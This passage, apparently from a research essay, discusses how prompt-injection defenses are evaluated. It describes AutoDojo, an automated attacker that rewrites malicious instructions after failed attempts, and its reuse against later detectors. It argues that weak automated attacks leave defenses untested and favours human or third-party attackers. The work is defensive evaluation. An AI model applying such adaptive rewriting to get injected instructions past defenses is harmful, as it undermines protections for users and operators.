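An early example of this problem comes from prompt injection. *AutoDojo* (2026) introduced an inexpensive automated attacker that rewrites a malicious instruction in response to earlier failures. Some of the ten defenses it was tested on still gave protection, especially those that restrict what the whole system can do. Two months later, *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) used AutoDojo as a ready-made adaptive test of its own detector, with Gemini 3.1 Pro rewriting each injection over six rounds. In October, *APEX* (2026) tried AutoDojo on another defense and found that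 it did little better than the original attacks. The paper left it out of the main results for that reason and said that a broader test would need stronger attacks.

The *APEX* team was open about this, and its defense may be sound. But when a weak automated attack fails, the designer cannot tell whether the failure is due to the defense or to the attack. Papernot's team was in the same position in 2015. For language models, where an attacker can write almost anything, Nasr and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluations also include human attackers.

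The second view seems right as long as designers run the agents themselves. Cheap agents would probably do more to prevent weak testing if conferences or rival teams ran them on every released defense, because outsiders could keep improving an attack after the designer would have stopped.
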